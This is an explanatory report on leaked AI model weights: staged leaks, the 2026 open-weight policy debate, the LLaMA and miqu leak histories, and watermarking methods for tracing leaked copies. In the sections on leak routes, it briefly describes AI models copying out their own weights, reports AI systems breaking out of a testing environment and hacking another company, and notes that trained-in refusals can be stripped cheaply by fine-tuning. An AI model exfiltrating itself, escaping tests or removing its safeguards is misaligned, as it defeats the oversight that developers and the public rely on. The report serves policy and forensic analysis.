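# Leaked AI model weights and the problem of proving who decided to release them

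## What a weight leak is and why it matters who decided

A weight leak occurs when an AI model's weights become public and the developer has not acknowledged deciding to release them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, while others guard them closely. Officials in the United States and China have discussed limits on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Any such limit creates a problem of proof, because when weights appear online and the developer says it never meant to release them, a regulator or court has to work out whether that is true.

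### Weights and who holds them

A language model predicts the next word in a text by turning the text into numbers, then multiplying and adding them over many layers. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them using an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. The program that runs the calculation is short by comparison and usually follows a well-known design, so keeping it secret protects little.

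The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is an ordinary computer file that costs little to copy. A model with 120 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A single leaked copy can spread widely because everyone who downloads it can pass on a perfect duplicate. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not those on private machines, so nobody can recall weights once they are out.

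Running a large model still takes powerful hardware. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports the view of a senior engineer at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, that publishing the biggest Chinese models changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten national security. This argument is less reassuring about a criminal group with money to rent servers than about hobbyists.

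An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. (It need not be open source, since the training code and data often stay private.) Most of the strongest models instead stay on the developer's servers, and people use them through an app or a software connection called an API. The developer can therefore log what people ask, refuse some requests, fix faults for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done this, because it cannot disable copies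 that people have already downloaded.

Someone who holds a model's weights can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls such external safeguards trivial to disable in open-weight models. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are stored in the weights, but a holder of the weights can remove them with further training. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a team that did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 of rented hardware, using a retraining method called LoRA.

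A developer that plans to publish can prepare for this to some extent. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can make a model ten times more resistant to later tampering than defences added after training. A closed model that leaks may have had no such preparation, because its developer expected to keep it on its own servers. A leak can therefore be more dangerous than an announced release of an equally capable model. It may also make a stronger model available, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, by several months according to the *Singapore Consensus* and by less than a year according to Bengio and colleagues.

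### How weights become public

Weights can reach the public by five routes.

- Announced publication: the developer decides to release the weights and puts its name to the decision.
- Careless exposure: someone leaves the file on a server without a password, or uploads it to a public folder by mistake. Nobody chose to publish, but somebody failed to take care.
- A recipient or employee acting alone: developers hand copies to researchers, customers and cloud companies, and their own staff have access too. Any of these people can pass a copy on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model known as miqu in 2024.
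- Outside theft: a hacker, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service breaks in and takes the file. This becomes a leak only if the thief publishes it. A state that steals a rival's model has good reason to keep it quiet.
- A model copying itself out: an AI system with access to its own weights sends them to an outside server without instructions to do so.

Self-copying, which sounds like the least plausible of these, has become harder to dismiss since *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* raised it in 2024 only as a possibility. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Breaking out of a test is different from a model copying out its own weights, and the incident is not evidence that any weights left OpenAI. But it does mean that if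 a developer one day blames a leak on the model itself, investigators will have to take that explanation seriously.

Security specialists worry most about theft, but Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in 2026 either. This is weak evidence about how often theft happens, because a thief who wants to use the model stays silent, and a victim with investors may do so too. The same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers. Its finding of no confirmed cases covers only theft, and LLaMA and miqu leaked through people who had received copies.

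In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that it imitates the stronger model's behaviour. This is not a leak in the sense used here, because the original weights stay where they were. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale. These accusations are easy to mistake for weight theft, and IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) used the word "stealing" in covering them.

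### The staged leak

A deliberate release is one in which the developer, or the state behind it, decided to publish the weights. A staged leak is a deliberate release disguised as carelessness, theft, a rogue insider's act or the model's own escape. From outside, a staged leak can look identical to a real one, because in both cases the same file appears on the same kind of website and the developer expresses dismay.

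Who decided matters to an enforcer, meaning the regulator, court, government or group of states that would punish a deliberate release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine for publishing is $1 billion and the enforcer can prove the decision behind one in ten releases disguised as leaks. A developer that announces its release pays $1 billion, while one that disguises the same release can expect to pay $100 million on average. A penalty that applies only to a proven decision to publish therefore rewards developers that can hide the decision. A bigger fine would deter some disguised releases as well as open ones, but it would also increase the amount a developer saves by disguising a release.

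Companies publish weights partly for the credit. Cheung and Wang quote Zhipu's Li Zixuan saying that a company can become "really famous" by opening its model and then earn money from related services. A developer that releases its own weights but pretends they were stolen gives up some of that benefit and looks incompetent. A government that mainly wants the model in circulation and does not care who gets the credit probably gives up less.

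An enforcer facing a leak needs to do both source tracing, which means working out which authorised copy or recipient the file came from, and intent finding, which means working out whether the developer or the state wanted it released. Tracing the source does not settle intent, because a file traced to one engineer's account may have been leaked by a thief who stole the password, an angry employee, or an employee following orders.

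### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Staged leaks of this kind would undermine rules that do not yet exist. A developer in the United States or China that wants its weights public can generally publish them, as the Chinese startup Moonshot AI did in July 2026. It released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang report that, in blind tests by developers, the model ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps.

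American officials began to talk about restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an essay on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, which also mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Much of the officials' complaint was about distillation, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes the threatened export controls as retaliation for it.

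The industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed it, Google and OpenAI signed after first holding back, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its closed-model business.

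Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the Anthropic website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the model's own alignment. They would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei conceded that this would require the Chinese Communist Party to agree.

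Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei argued that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence takes years. Testing should settle such questions case by case. The Tech Policy Press article similarly argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that open models should carry the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

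A developer could use a staged leak to get around the proposed testing requirement, just as it could get around a ban. The requirement to test before release applies only to developers that release their models. If a model fails the test, or the developer doesn't want to submit it, a staged leak would still make the weights public. Even the moderate position in the American debate therefore needs a way to deal with a developer that claims it didn't release the model.

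### Rules in force and rules proposed

As of early December 2026, no general American ban on publishing weights appears to be in force. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A month earlier Meyers (2026), with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but argues that any licensing system should carry free-speech protections either way.

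Current enforcement targets related matters rather than weights that are already public. The June directive to Anthropic concerned models on the company's own servers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule announced in November restricts sales of AI chips. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) points to procurement bans, which limit what public bodies may buy. Zhou also notes that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation. Sanctions, liability for hosts and Amodei's global testing regime remain proposals. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. That seems about right for weights already published, but the June directive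 suggests it is too sweeping for models that a company still hosts.

In China, the closest thing to a working limit is a company's own policy. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the rules that DeepSeek, a leading open-weight developer, published on 3 December. DeepSeek assigns each model one of three levels for each area of risk. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released after ordinary safety checks. One that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee of at least seven members. One that reaches the level of the leading closed models also needs the committee's approval, along with evidence of a wide enough safety margin. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the server-side filters, since those will not accompany the weights. The policy is voluntary, and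 Liu cautions that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when money is at stake. Still, a formal approval step should leave a record of who agreed to a release, which anyone investigating a later "leak" would want to see.

State limits on releasing AI models are under discussion in China. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed simple registration for basic models, security assessment and export controls for frontier models, and, in principle, a ban on openly releasing technology that bears on national security. Cheung and Wang, writing in August, found that the idea was gaining support but had not become law. They also cite a Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings,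 officials also discussed whether China's National Security Law should make it a crime to leak or steal AI technology.

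## How the LLaMA and miqu weights got out

Meta and Mistral lost control of the LLaMA and miqu weights through people they had given copies to. Meta sent LLaMA to outside researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted it on a public message board. Mistral, a French company, gave a few customers early access to the model later known as miqu. When the files appeared online in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Some observers wondered whether either company minded. There is enough public evidence to reconstruct both leaks almost day by day, but much less about what anyone inside the companies wanted.

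### Meta's restricted release

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil society had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided each case separately. The licence allowed research but not commercial use. Meta said it had set these limits to prevent misuse, and that it wanted more people to be able to study such models, since few could afford to train one.

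Meta had a recent reason to be cautious. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that the company had opened an earlier model, Galactica, to everyone in November 2022. Galactica was trained on scientific texts, but it cited papers that did not exist and explained the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta shut down the demonstration after three days of criticism. When someone asked why LLaMA came with restrictions, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, replied that people had thrown vitriol at the company the last time it made a language model available to everyone. No law required the restrictions; Meta chose them, although it had published earlier models outright.

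The New York Times (2023) reported that, even with the restrictions, Meta released LLaMA to about 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 had their copies when the leak happened. The researchers downloaded the files to their own machines instead of using the model on Meta's servers, and after that only the licence and their own good faith kept them from passing the files on.

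With that many recipients, a leak becomes likely even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. Nobody knows how likely each recipient was to pass on the files, but if each of 4,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999<sup>4000</sup>, or about 98%. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it would still be about 33%.

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described the leaked LLaMA model as the most powerful language model available to the public, with test results that matched or beat those of much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

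### From 4chan to a public mirror

CyberScoop reported that a link to the LLaMA weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post a day earlier, at 9:45 on Thursday evening Indian time, and gives the poster's username as "llamanon". The post was in a long-running thread where hobbyists tried out chatbots for role-play.

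The link led to a torrent. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to take down. Someone soon filed a request on LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, asking Meta to add the torrent to its instructions. The requester described this in the title as a way to "save bandwidth" and included the form that Meta used for applications, apparently to mock the process.

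On the night of 4 March, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, began downloading the torrent. Presser described what followed in an interview with The Verge, a technology news site, and posted the transcript online as shawwn (2023). The download was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working link to Meta's servers. Meta had sent the link to whoever leaked the model, and that person had apparently left it in the torrent by accident.

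Presser wrote a short script that used the link and put it on GitHub. The project's page, shawwn's *llama-dl*, reports that all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, downloaded in a little over 19 minutes. Meta shut off the link within about two hours of Presser's announcement. Presser noted the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, apparently on Sunday 5 March. By 3:58 a.m., little more than an hour later, Presser had restored the fast download by copying everything to a commercial storage service and changing the script to use the copy.

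Presser's announcement of the new copy drew more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had used the copy. Not all of them needed expensive equipment. According to a later version of the page by shawwn, one user reported running the largest model on a single rented graphics processor for $1.50 an hour.

### The personal download link

The link was the best clue to the leaker's identity. Presser thought Meta had probably vetted each applicant and generated a separate link for each person it approved. If so, Meta could look up who had received the link in the torrent. Presser said it would be shocking if Meta did not do this. Presser was an outsider guessing about Meta's records, but the guess was reasonable because the link worked and Meta was able to switch it off.

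Analytics India Magazine gave a slightly different account, in which the leaker had left a unique identifier "in the leaked model" that existed specifically to catch leakers. Presser, who had handled the files, described a link in a download script that accompanied the weights. Such a link is a weaker safeguard than a mark in the weights, because it helps an investigator only when the leaker overlooks it. It may not have been meant to catch leakers, since a company that sends restricted files to thousands of people has ordinary reasons to give each of them a separate link, such as being able to cancel one without cancelling the rest.

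Presser also compared the files from Meta's server with those in the torrent. The torrent software accepted them as identical, so the leaker had not altered the weights. Presser had only the leaker's link to test, so the comparison does not show whether other recipients got exactly the same files.

By matching the link, Meta could have identified the person it had sent it to, but this would not have proved that the person posted the torrent. Someone else could have used the link, just as Presser downloaded the entire model from Meta with a link meant for another person.

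If CyberScoop's date is right, the link kept working for more than a day after the torrent appeared. Meta closed it only after Presser drew attention to it. It was a weekend, and perhaps nobody at Meta had looked inside the torrent. An investigator would want to know when Meta's staff first opened the torrent and when they first checked the link against their list.

No public account appears to name the recipient. Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta because the company had been sending links to selected outsiders, but that is an inference too. Meta does not seem to have announced the result of any investigation, and no lawsuit or prosecution against the leaker seems to be publicly known. The company may have dealt with the recipient privately, for example by complaining to their employer, or decided that publicly pursuing a researcher would do it more harm than the leak had. Presser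 similarly suggested that Meta would damage its reputation among AI researchers if it went after people who used the link.

### Meta's takedowns and the release of Llama 2

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still believed its way of releasing the model balanced responsibility with openness. Meta blamed people outside the company but did not explain what they had done. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep its open research practices despite the leak.

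At the same time, Meta asked websites to remove copies of the LLaMA weights. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted the text of an early notice in which Meta called an upload an unauthorised distribution of its property. Vice reported that this upload was on GitHub, while other accounts place it on Hugging Face. Delangue also warned users against uploading the weights.

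Presser's page stayed up for another two weeks. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about it through a contractor, OpSec Online. The page offered a script and instructions but did not host the weights. Other users had copied the page into their own accounts, and Meta alleged that all or most of those copies also infringed its rights. GitHub took down the whole network of 403 projects.

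In the notice, Meta also asked GitHub to take appropriate action against the account holder. The notice relied on copyright, which is an uncertain basis because a training program, rather than a human author, sets the values of the weights. These efforts are only modest evidence against the idea that Meta wanted the leak, because a takedown notice takes little effort to send and a company that was secretly pleased could have sent one too.

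Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA restricted had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model had surprised him and other leaders. Researchers wanted to examine how it worked, and businesses wanted a model they could adapt and run themselves. A law firm could train a version for legal work and own the result, and a health company could keep patients' records on its own machines. People wrote to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging Meta to open the model, and the leaders began holding weekly calls about what to do with the next one.

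Competitors noticed the same demand. In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that the company was losing its edge to open models such as LLaMA. Fortune (2023) reported on the memo after the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it in May. Sernau wrote that the leak had given outside developers their first really capable model to build on. The leaked version had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so they had to add those abilities themselves.

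Meta's executives were still giving different public messages about openness. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research there, told VentureBeat in April that many people would have been happy for LLaMA to be completely open, but that she did not think this was "the responsible thing to do today". In May LeCun told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". These statements are compatible, since Pineau was talking about one model and LeCun about the industry. But they suggest that people inside Meta wanted different things, which makes it hard to say what Meta as a company wanted when the weights leaked.

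Meta released the next model, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. Anyone could download the weights for research or commercial use, although Meta restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. According to Goldman, executives had objected, asking how Meta would ever charge for something that customers were used to getting free, and what would happen legally if someone used the model for a hacking spree. LeCun said that Zuckerberg made the final decision himself.

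The open strategy seems to have worked for Meta, at least for a while. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that opening Llama had helped Meta catch up quickly with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, partly because thousands of outside developers were improving the models. Goldman also mentions a drawback of openness, citing a Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama.

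It is harder to say how much of this Meta owes to the leak. The leak let Meta's leaders see what people would do with the weights of its best language model before they had to decide about Llama 2, and without their having chosen to release them openly. But Meta had a long history of publishing its AI work. LeCun had asked about publishing before he joined in 2013, and Galactica had been open until the criticism began. Meta might have opened Llama 2 without any leak, perhaps later or after a longer argument.

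### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), sent Zuckerberg the most pointed official response. They put "leak" in quotation marks in their first sentence. They wrote that the full model had "regrettably, but predictably" appeared on BitTorrent within days, and that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, given how few protections seemed to be built in.

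Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also raised the question of motive in their letter. They wrote that Meta described the event as a leak, yet its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. They were presumably referring to LeCun's remarks in May. In the accompanying press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), they said that Meta had "only purported" to limit the model to approved researchers.

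In saying that Meta should have known what would happen, the senators accused it of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, rather than of staging the leak. They pointed to the seemingly light safeguards, the lack of any meaningful assessment of what would happen if the model spread, and Meta's sparse documentation compared with what OpenAI had published for GPT-4. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The remark about commercial success hints at something worse than negligence, but the senators offered no evidence connecting LeCun's views with the person who posted the torrent.

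Their nine questions, which they wanted Meta to answer by 15 June, had the same emphasis. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent the weights from spreading, and who inside and outside the company had taken part in the decision. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and giving researchers access through an API, and they requested copies of takedown notices. Some of the answers would have helped an investigator, but they did not ask who had leaked the model or whether Meta had matched the link in the torrent to a recipient, although Presser had described the link publicly three months earlier.

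Meta had a fair defence against the charge of negligence. It had been more careful with LLaMA than with Galactica, and there was no rule or settled custom for sharing weights with researchers. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that the field had no strong norms on this and that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk. He pointed out that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest closed models, and that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model of similar size. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the letter as a way of intimidating, rather than regulating, companies that publish models.

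These replies mainly address whether LLaMA was dangerous, and do less to answer the senators' point that the leak was predictable. If thousands of people can download a file that many others want, somebody will probably share it, and Meta could have foreseen that in February. The New York Times reported fears among Meta's legal and policy teams about what releasing the model might lead to. Any written warnings from those teams would be good evidence of what the company foresaw.

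Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the senators' letter. At a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, and around the same time he defended open models on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argued that such models were still quite limited, and that releasing them openly would need to be reconsidered if AI ever became superintelligent. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, which covered his remarks, called LLaMA "half-published, half-leaked". No formal answer to the senators' nine questions appears to have become public. Meta released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter.

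### miqu

Around 28 January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face as "miqu-1-70b". The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan. The account did not say who had made the model. VentureBeat reported that over the next few days users tried to work this out from the files and the model's behavior.

According to the model's page, its prompt format, the layout in which a user's messages have to reach the model, was the same as Mistral's. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, often so that it will run on cheaper machines, and usually with some loss of quality. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but 35 at half a byte each.

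The model's performance further reduced the number of likely sources, because few developers could have made it. On EQ-Bench, a test of how well models understand emotions, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of users' early tests, and in some it beat the stronger Mistral Medium. These clues correctly pointed to Mistral, but they could not show how the files had left the company, and a stranger could have imitated the name and the prompt format.

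Some users suspected that Mistral had released the model covertly, because it had recently published Mixtral by posting a torrent and was known for releasing models with little or no announcement. But it had published Mixtral under its own name and suffered no obvious harm, so it had less reason to hide a release. Other users guessed that an employee or a customer had acted alone.

### Mistral's response

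On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. He said Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. He added that Mistral had finished the main part of the training on the day it released its own first model, Mistral 7B.

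Within about three days, Mensch was able to describe the type of person and the type of organisation behind the leak, but he did not say how he knew. The watermark could have identified the customer if it was a recipient watermark, which differs from copy to copy. A mark that is the same in every copy would show only that the model belongs to Mistral, and Mensch did not specify which kind this was. Mistral had only a few customers, so it could also have found the source by asking them, or one of them could have come forward.

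Mensch said that the leaked version was quantised, but not whether Mistral had supplied it in that form or the employee had compressed it. He also said that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly", which is an odd description of something that only a few customers had received. He may have meant that Mistral had not guarded it closely. That would support his account, because loosely held files leak more easily, but it would also come close to admitting that the company had taken little care.

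Mistral seems not to have tried to remove the files in those first days. Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still there when VentureBeat published its article, and The Decoder saw no sign of a plan to take them down.

One user did ask for their removal, arguing in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's page that leaving a leaked model online would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing their work. Most of the replies were hostile or joking. One person said that Mistral "seems to not care" and told Hugging Face to contact the company before deleting anything, while another promised to upload the model again if it disappeared. Someone else claimed that Llama 2 would never have existed without the leak of the first LLaMA. That claim goes further than the evidence from inside Meta,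 but the two leaks are connected, since miqu was a retrained version of Llama 2.

Removing the files would have achieved little by then, because Labonne was already sharing a link to another user's uncompressed version and people were expecting further adaptations. But asking for their removal would have taken Mistral very little effort, and Meta had sent such requests when its own chances of containing a leak were similarly hopeless. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported any action against the customer or the employee, and Mensch named neither. Mistral may have ended the customer's access or acted under its contract in private.

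### The two leaks compared

| | LLaMA, March 2023 | miqu, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held copies | About 4,000 outside researchers, as well as Meta | A few early-access customers, as well as Mistral |
| What could be traced | A personal download link in the torrent, which Meta could probably match to one recipient | A watermark, which may or may not have identified the customer |
| Whom the company blamed | People who got around the approval process | An unnamed employee of an unnamed customer |
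| What it did about the copies | Closed the link and sent takedown notices | Asked for attribution, with no takedown request reported |
| What it gained | Outside developers, and proof of demand before it opened Llama 2 | Attention for its technology and its next model |
| What it lost | Control of the model, and some goodwill in Congress | Control of an old model that still rivalled its best ones |
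| Who was punished | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |

Neither leak is evidence that a company has staged one. Meta's has a simple innocent explanation, which is that thousands of people had the files and any one of them could have leaked them. The personal link in the torrent fits that explanation well. The gains that make Meta look suspicious came months later, and it could have benefited from a leak it did not want. LeCun describes executives who were surprised by the demand and argued about how to respond.

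The public evidence on miqu is thinner, because the explanation comes from Mensch alone and nobody outside Mistral appears to have checked it. But the case for a covert release rests only on an inference from the company's style. Mensch's explanation also included the slightly awkward admission that Mistral had served early customers a retrained version of another company's model. If Mistral had wanted a publicity stunt, it could have chosen a model entirely its own.

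Both companies benefited from leaks they said they had not chosen. Meta learned how developers would use its weights, and the leaker took part of the blame for their release. People spent several days excitedly testing Mistral's old model, and Mensch used the attention to hint at a better one. Neither company appears to have paid a fine or gone to court over its leak. An enforcer who treated a benefit to the developer as proof of a staged leak would therefore have found against both companies, probably wrongly.

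The two cases are weak evidence of how often developers would stage leaks if publishing weights were illegal. Meta and Mistral could legally publish weights in 2023 and 2024, and both published other models under their own names. Disguising a release as a leak might still have spared Meta some criticism of the kind that followed Galactica.

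## Tracing a leaked copy to the person who held it

When a suspicious model appears online, an investigator may need to find out whether it is a particular developer's model and, if so, whose copy leaked. An ownership test compares the suspect model with the developer's original. The investigator can trace the leaked copy only if the developer put a different watermark in each recipient's copy of the weights before handing it over. Neither the download link in the LLaMA torrent nor miqu's unexplained watermark was a public test of these methods.

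### Is it the developer's model?

An investigator can identify an unaltered copy by checking that its weights match the original's exactly. But people who share models often compress them or fine-tune them (train them further on new data). These changes usually move each weight only a little, whereas models trained separately have unrelated weights. An investigator with both files can therefore usually identify an altered copy by measuring how similar the weights are.

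Tracing a copy is harder if the suspect model runs on someone else's server and the investigator can only send it questions. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) describes a test for this case that relies on memorised text. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it on 100 secretly chosen news texts. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, and it gives a noticeably higher probability to wording it has memorised than to a version with some words swapped. The investigator measures this gap for each of the 100 texts, then subtracts the gap in a comparison model trained on similar texts, because some wordings are more probable in any model.

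Xu and colleagues tried this on versions of Falcon, Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion weights. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of texts the model had never trained on would count as memorised. In unaltered models, 97% to 100% of the secret texts counted as memorised. The share ranged from 15% to 98% after fine-tuning on other data. For Llama 2, it ranged from 13% to 72% after pruning, which deletes part of a model. The test also worked when they merged the marked Mistral model with an unmarked one, even when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mixture.

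The low figures are better evidence than they look. If a model had never seen the secret texts, about 5 of the 100 would pass by chance, and the probability of 15 or more passing would be about 1 in 7,000, assuming the texts behave independently. A bigger practical problem is that the investigator needs the probabilities the model gives to words, which many online services do not show.

A developer that never marked its model may still be able to identify it. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for image generators that leaves the model unchanged. Image generators reconstruct pictures from their training data slightly more accurately than other pictures, so the developer keeps a list of training pictures secret and later tests whether the suspect model reconstructs them unusually well. The result is positive only if chance would produce such accurate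 reconstructions less than one time in a million and the suspect model also differs clearly from independently trained models.

The person claiming ownership may be lying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examines how a dishonest accuser could claim a model that someone else trained independently. Requiring developers to register their evidence with a timestamp stops an accuser from inventing a mark after seeing the other model. But an accuser may still be able to make a false claim by registering evidence in advance that will also fit models nobody has made yet.

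An enforcer will often find it easy to establish who owns a leaked model. Meta and Mistral both admitted that the leaked models were theirs, and a developer staging a leak would probably do the same, since it would need to explain the leak rather than deny it. There is more likely to be a dispute over whose copy leaked.

### Giving each recipient a codeword

To tell copies apart, the developer builds a different codeword, such as a string of ones and zeros, into each recipient's copy. The developer can record a bit in the weights, for example by nudging a chosen group of them up for a one and down for a zero, or in the model's behaviour, for example in how it responds to a secret phrase. An investigator needs the file to read bits from the weights, but can read bits from the behaviour by questioning the running model.

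Suppose there are 1,000 recipients. Ten bits give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 codewords, which is just enough, but leaves nearly all of them in use. If fine-tuning or compression flips a single bit, there is about a 98% chance that the damaged codeword belongs to another recipient, and the investigator will accuse an innocent person.

Longer codewords avoid this by leaving most of the possible strings unused. Suppose each recipient gets 64 random bits, and the investigator names someone only if at least 54 of them match. An innocent recipient will match about 32 by luck, and the chance that any of the 999 innocent recipients reaches 54 is about 1 in 100,000. If altering the model flips each bit with 10% probability, the true source will still reach 54 about 95% of the time.

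The risk of a false match also grows with the number of suspects. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish between checking a claim about one named user and searching through all users. They built 48-bit codewords into the image generator Stable Diffusion so that every picture it produces carries the codeword, and they required 41 bits to match. With random codewords, an innocent suspect would match by accident about once in 3 million cases, while a search through 10,000 users would produce an accidental match about once in 320 searches.

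In their tests, Fei and colleagues read about 99.5% of the bits correctly and almost always identified the source among 10,000 users. They found almost no false matches in 1,000 pictures from an unmarked model. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, they could still read more than 90% of the bits, enough on average to reach the threshold.

### When recipients combine their copies

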